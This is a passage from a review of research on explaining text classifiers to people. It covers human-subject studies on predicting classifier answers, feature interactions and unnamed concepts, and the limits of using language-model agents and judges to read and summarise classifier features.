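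| Task | Reviews, random words | Reviews, best method | Abstracts, random words | Abstracts, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a good classifier from a worse one | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| Guess the predicted class from three excerpts | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Find the right class when the classifier is unsure | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

People could usually tell which class a few well-chosen words supported. But on reviews, no explanation method was significantly better than random words at helping them identify the worse of two classifiers, even though the classifiers' F1 scores were 0.90 and 0.81. When the classifier's confidence was low, people scored well if its prediction was right and badly if it was wrong, whichever method they saw, so they seem mostly to have followed the prediction. When explanations were of similar quality, people tended to prefer those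 with more excerpts.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured more directly how well people predict a classifier's answers. In one test, students studied 16 sentences from film reviews together with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for new sentences. They then studied the same 16 sentences with explanations and made their predictions again. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so knowing the right class didn't help. In another test, students saw a sentence and the classifier's answer, then predicted its answer to the same sentence with some words changed.

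On text, the students were right 62.7% of the time without explanations. Five kinds of explanation, including LIME, changed this by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points, none of it statistically significant. On a second task, where a model predicted people's income from a table of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points. With only 32 students, the study could easily have missed a gain of several points on text. Some students said they had trouble remembering what they learned from the 16 examples, which they couldn't look at while predicting. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that the explanations students rated highly did more to help them answer correctly.

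Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, built ECO-Concept, a text classifier with 20 learned concepts and a single dense layer of weights on top. Explanations raised people's accuracy in predicting its answers from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer reviews and from 70.8% to 86.7% on AG News. But people saw an explanation of the same text they were asked about, including how much each concept contributed to each class, so they could read the answer off the explanation. Hase and Bansal had deliberately prevented this. The study is good evidence that lay people can read these contributions for one text, but not that they can predict the classifier's answer for a new text.

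In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its own answers to yes/no questions. Twenty-eight people predicted its answers to altered versions of the questions. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. GPT-4 isn't a text classifier in the sense used here, but readers of a classifier's features could become overconfident in the same way.

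None of these studies gave people a description of a text classifier's features and then asked them to predict its decisions on new texts. The closest is Wong and colleagues' test with photographs, in which five features and their weights helped people a lot.

### Many features at once

A dense layer adds up its features, so no feature changes how another affects a class's score. Someone who looks only at the few largest contributions may still expect the wrong class, because many small ones can outweigh them, as in the earlier example with BERT's 768 features. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's 2021 survey cites research finding that people's explanations are selective and rarely refer to probabilities, which suggests that this mistake would be common.

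Features can interact if there is another layer between them and the classes. The network that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested in 2019 had 150 features followed by a hidden layer of 150 units. They built decision trees to imitate the part of the network after the features. For product reviews, the trees were 38 and 45 levels deep and each had more than 5,500 nodes, but they did not reproduce the network's decisions perfectly. The survey suggests that even machine-learning experts may find a tree of ten levels frustrating. For scientific abstracts, trees with 325 to 565 nodes were enough.

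These trees probably make the network look more complicated than it is. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it needs many branches even to approximate a plain sum. But listing the possible interactions is no easier, because 30 features form 435 pairs and 6,144 form almost 19 million.

Readers also have to notice combinations that a model ignores. The apartment model's weight for bathrooms was reasonable for most apartments. The model went wrong because it had no term for the number of bathrooms relative to bedrooms, and a list of weights doesn't show that a term is missing. Similarly, a text classifier might have one feature for praise and another for quotations, and add them up even when a reviewer quotes praise in order to disagree with it. A reader might not think of this case even if the descriptions of both features are correct.

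### Patterns without a name

Some patterns are easier to recognise than to name. Suppose a feature has a high value for polite complaints from customers who still plan to come back. A reader may learn to spot such reviews but remember the feature by a label that is much too broad, such as "polite" or "complaint".

Researchers can test whether people recognise a concept without asking them to name it. Sun and colleagues showed people four excerpts, three from the same concept, and asked them to pick the odd one out. With ECO-Concept, people were right 70 to 90% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 25% for guessing. Only 60 to 85% of the concepts had a clear meaning, but some of the rest may be patterns that people would recognise. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports a study in which 72 people looked for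 the odd one out among pictures, and also named concepts in one or two words or wrote "no pattern". Comparing the two kinds of answer for each concept would show which ones people can recognise but not name.

Someone who recognises a pattern but has no name for it can still look up its weight and predict which way it will shift the classifier's decision. Without a name, it is harder to discuss the pattern with colleagues, search for it in other texts, or decide whether it is fair evidence for a class.

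People can also misread a feature because they already have a word in mind for it. *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring dictionary features, gives the example of a user interested in superheroes who found a feature that seemed related. When the user tried new inputs, the feature responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. Word clouds make this kind of mistake easy because they list phrases and leave readers to supply the category. The crowd workers who kept "his surgical expertise" in FIND's biography classifier were looking for occupations, and the phrase suggested one. Asking ten people instead of one helps only if they don't all expect the same thing.

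### AI agents as readers

A language model can easily process 61,440 answers. Researchers already use such models to describe neurons and dictionary features one at a time. AI agents could also read the whole list, examine the dense layer and report to a person. This would solve most of the labour problem, and the agents could repeat the work whenever someone retrains the classifier.

Sun and colleagues give some support for relying on such readers. They asked 42 people how much they agreed with GPT-4o's summaries of ECO-Concept's concepts, and average ratings for the seven tasks ranged from 4.14 to 4.63 out of 5. But people saw each summary next to three of the texts that activated the concept most, so a summary that was too broad could still get a high rating.

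Some researchers test explanations on language models instead of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends this by citing a positive correlation between such tests and people's judgements of how useful explanations are. But in Hong and Roth's study, the language-model judge agreed with people's yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, when flipping a coin would give 50%. Explanations also improved the judges' accuracy by 15 to 32 points on average, compared with two points for people, although the people saw a smaller set of questions. A report that helps another AI system may therefore do little for its human reader.

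In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of several text classifiers. Half of the classifiers' answers in the test sets were wrong, so always naming the correct class would score 50%. Given only the names of the classes and no information about the classifier, the language models still scored above 70% on several collections, probably because the same texts were difficult for them and for the classifiers. Adding explanations changed the scores little. For a classifier of short biographies, one method described *dentist* with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor", but both led to the same average score of 0.712.

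Hiding the class names did not solve the problem, because the best "explanation" then just named the predicted class, which reveals nothing about how the classifier works. *ALMANACS* (2023), an earlier benchmark, had warned that explanations can help with prediction even if the method that produced them uses no information about the model's internals.

An agent that reads features could likewise describe how a sensible spam filter would work instead of how this one does. The risk is greatest for spurious cues, since a sensible filter wouldn't use them. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors and using several language models. But three of the four models they tested agreed on about 85% of their predictions, so a second or third agent may add little independent information.

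A person therefore has to check the report, and random checks are weak. If the person examines 100 of 6,144 descriptions and finds no mistakes, then at the usual 95% confidence level, up to 3% of all the descriptions, or about 180, could still be wrong. If a single feature contains a spurious cue that the agent overlooked, the sample has only a 1.6% chance of including it. Checking the features that contribute most to decisions is a better use of time. Specific claims are also easy to check, though omissions are much harder to find. If the report says that customers' names count towards spam, the person can change the names in some emails and see whether the scores move.

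It is debatable whether someone who has read such a report understands the classifier. They don't by Lipton's definition of simulatability, because they can't step through its calculations. A summary could still pass the easier test proposed by testingthewaters, which is whether it helps people predict what a model will do, especially if it helped them predict the classifier's mistakes. Readers' impressions are a poor substitute for this test, since Hong and Roth's participants gained much more confidence than accuracy. The same caution applies to studies of preference. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), for example, asked people whether they preferred highlighted words or a language model's narrative as an explanation of a fake-review classifier.

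A short report on 6,144 features also has to leave most of them out, so it cannot meet all of the older principles described in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, under which explanations should be truthful and complete but not overwhelming. It therefore matters who decides what to omit. A person who asks an agent whether a filter penalises certain nationalities has already chosen what to cover, and can check the answer by changing the nationalities in a few hundred messages. An agent asked only to summarise the filter has to decide whether to mention nationality.
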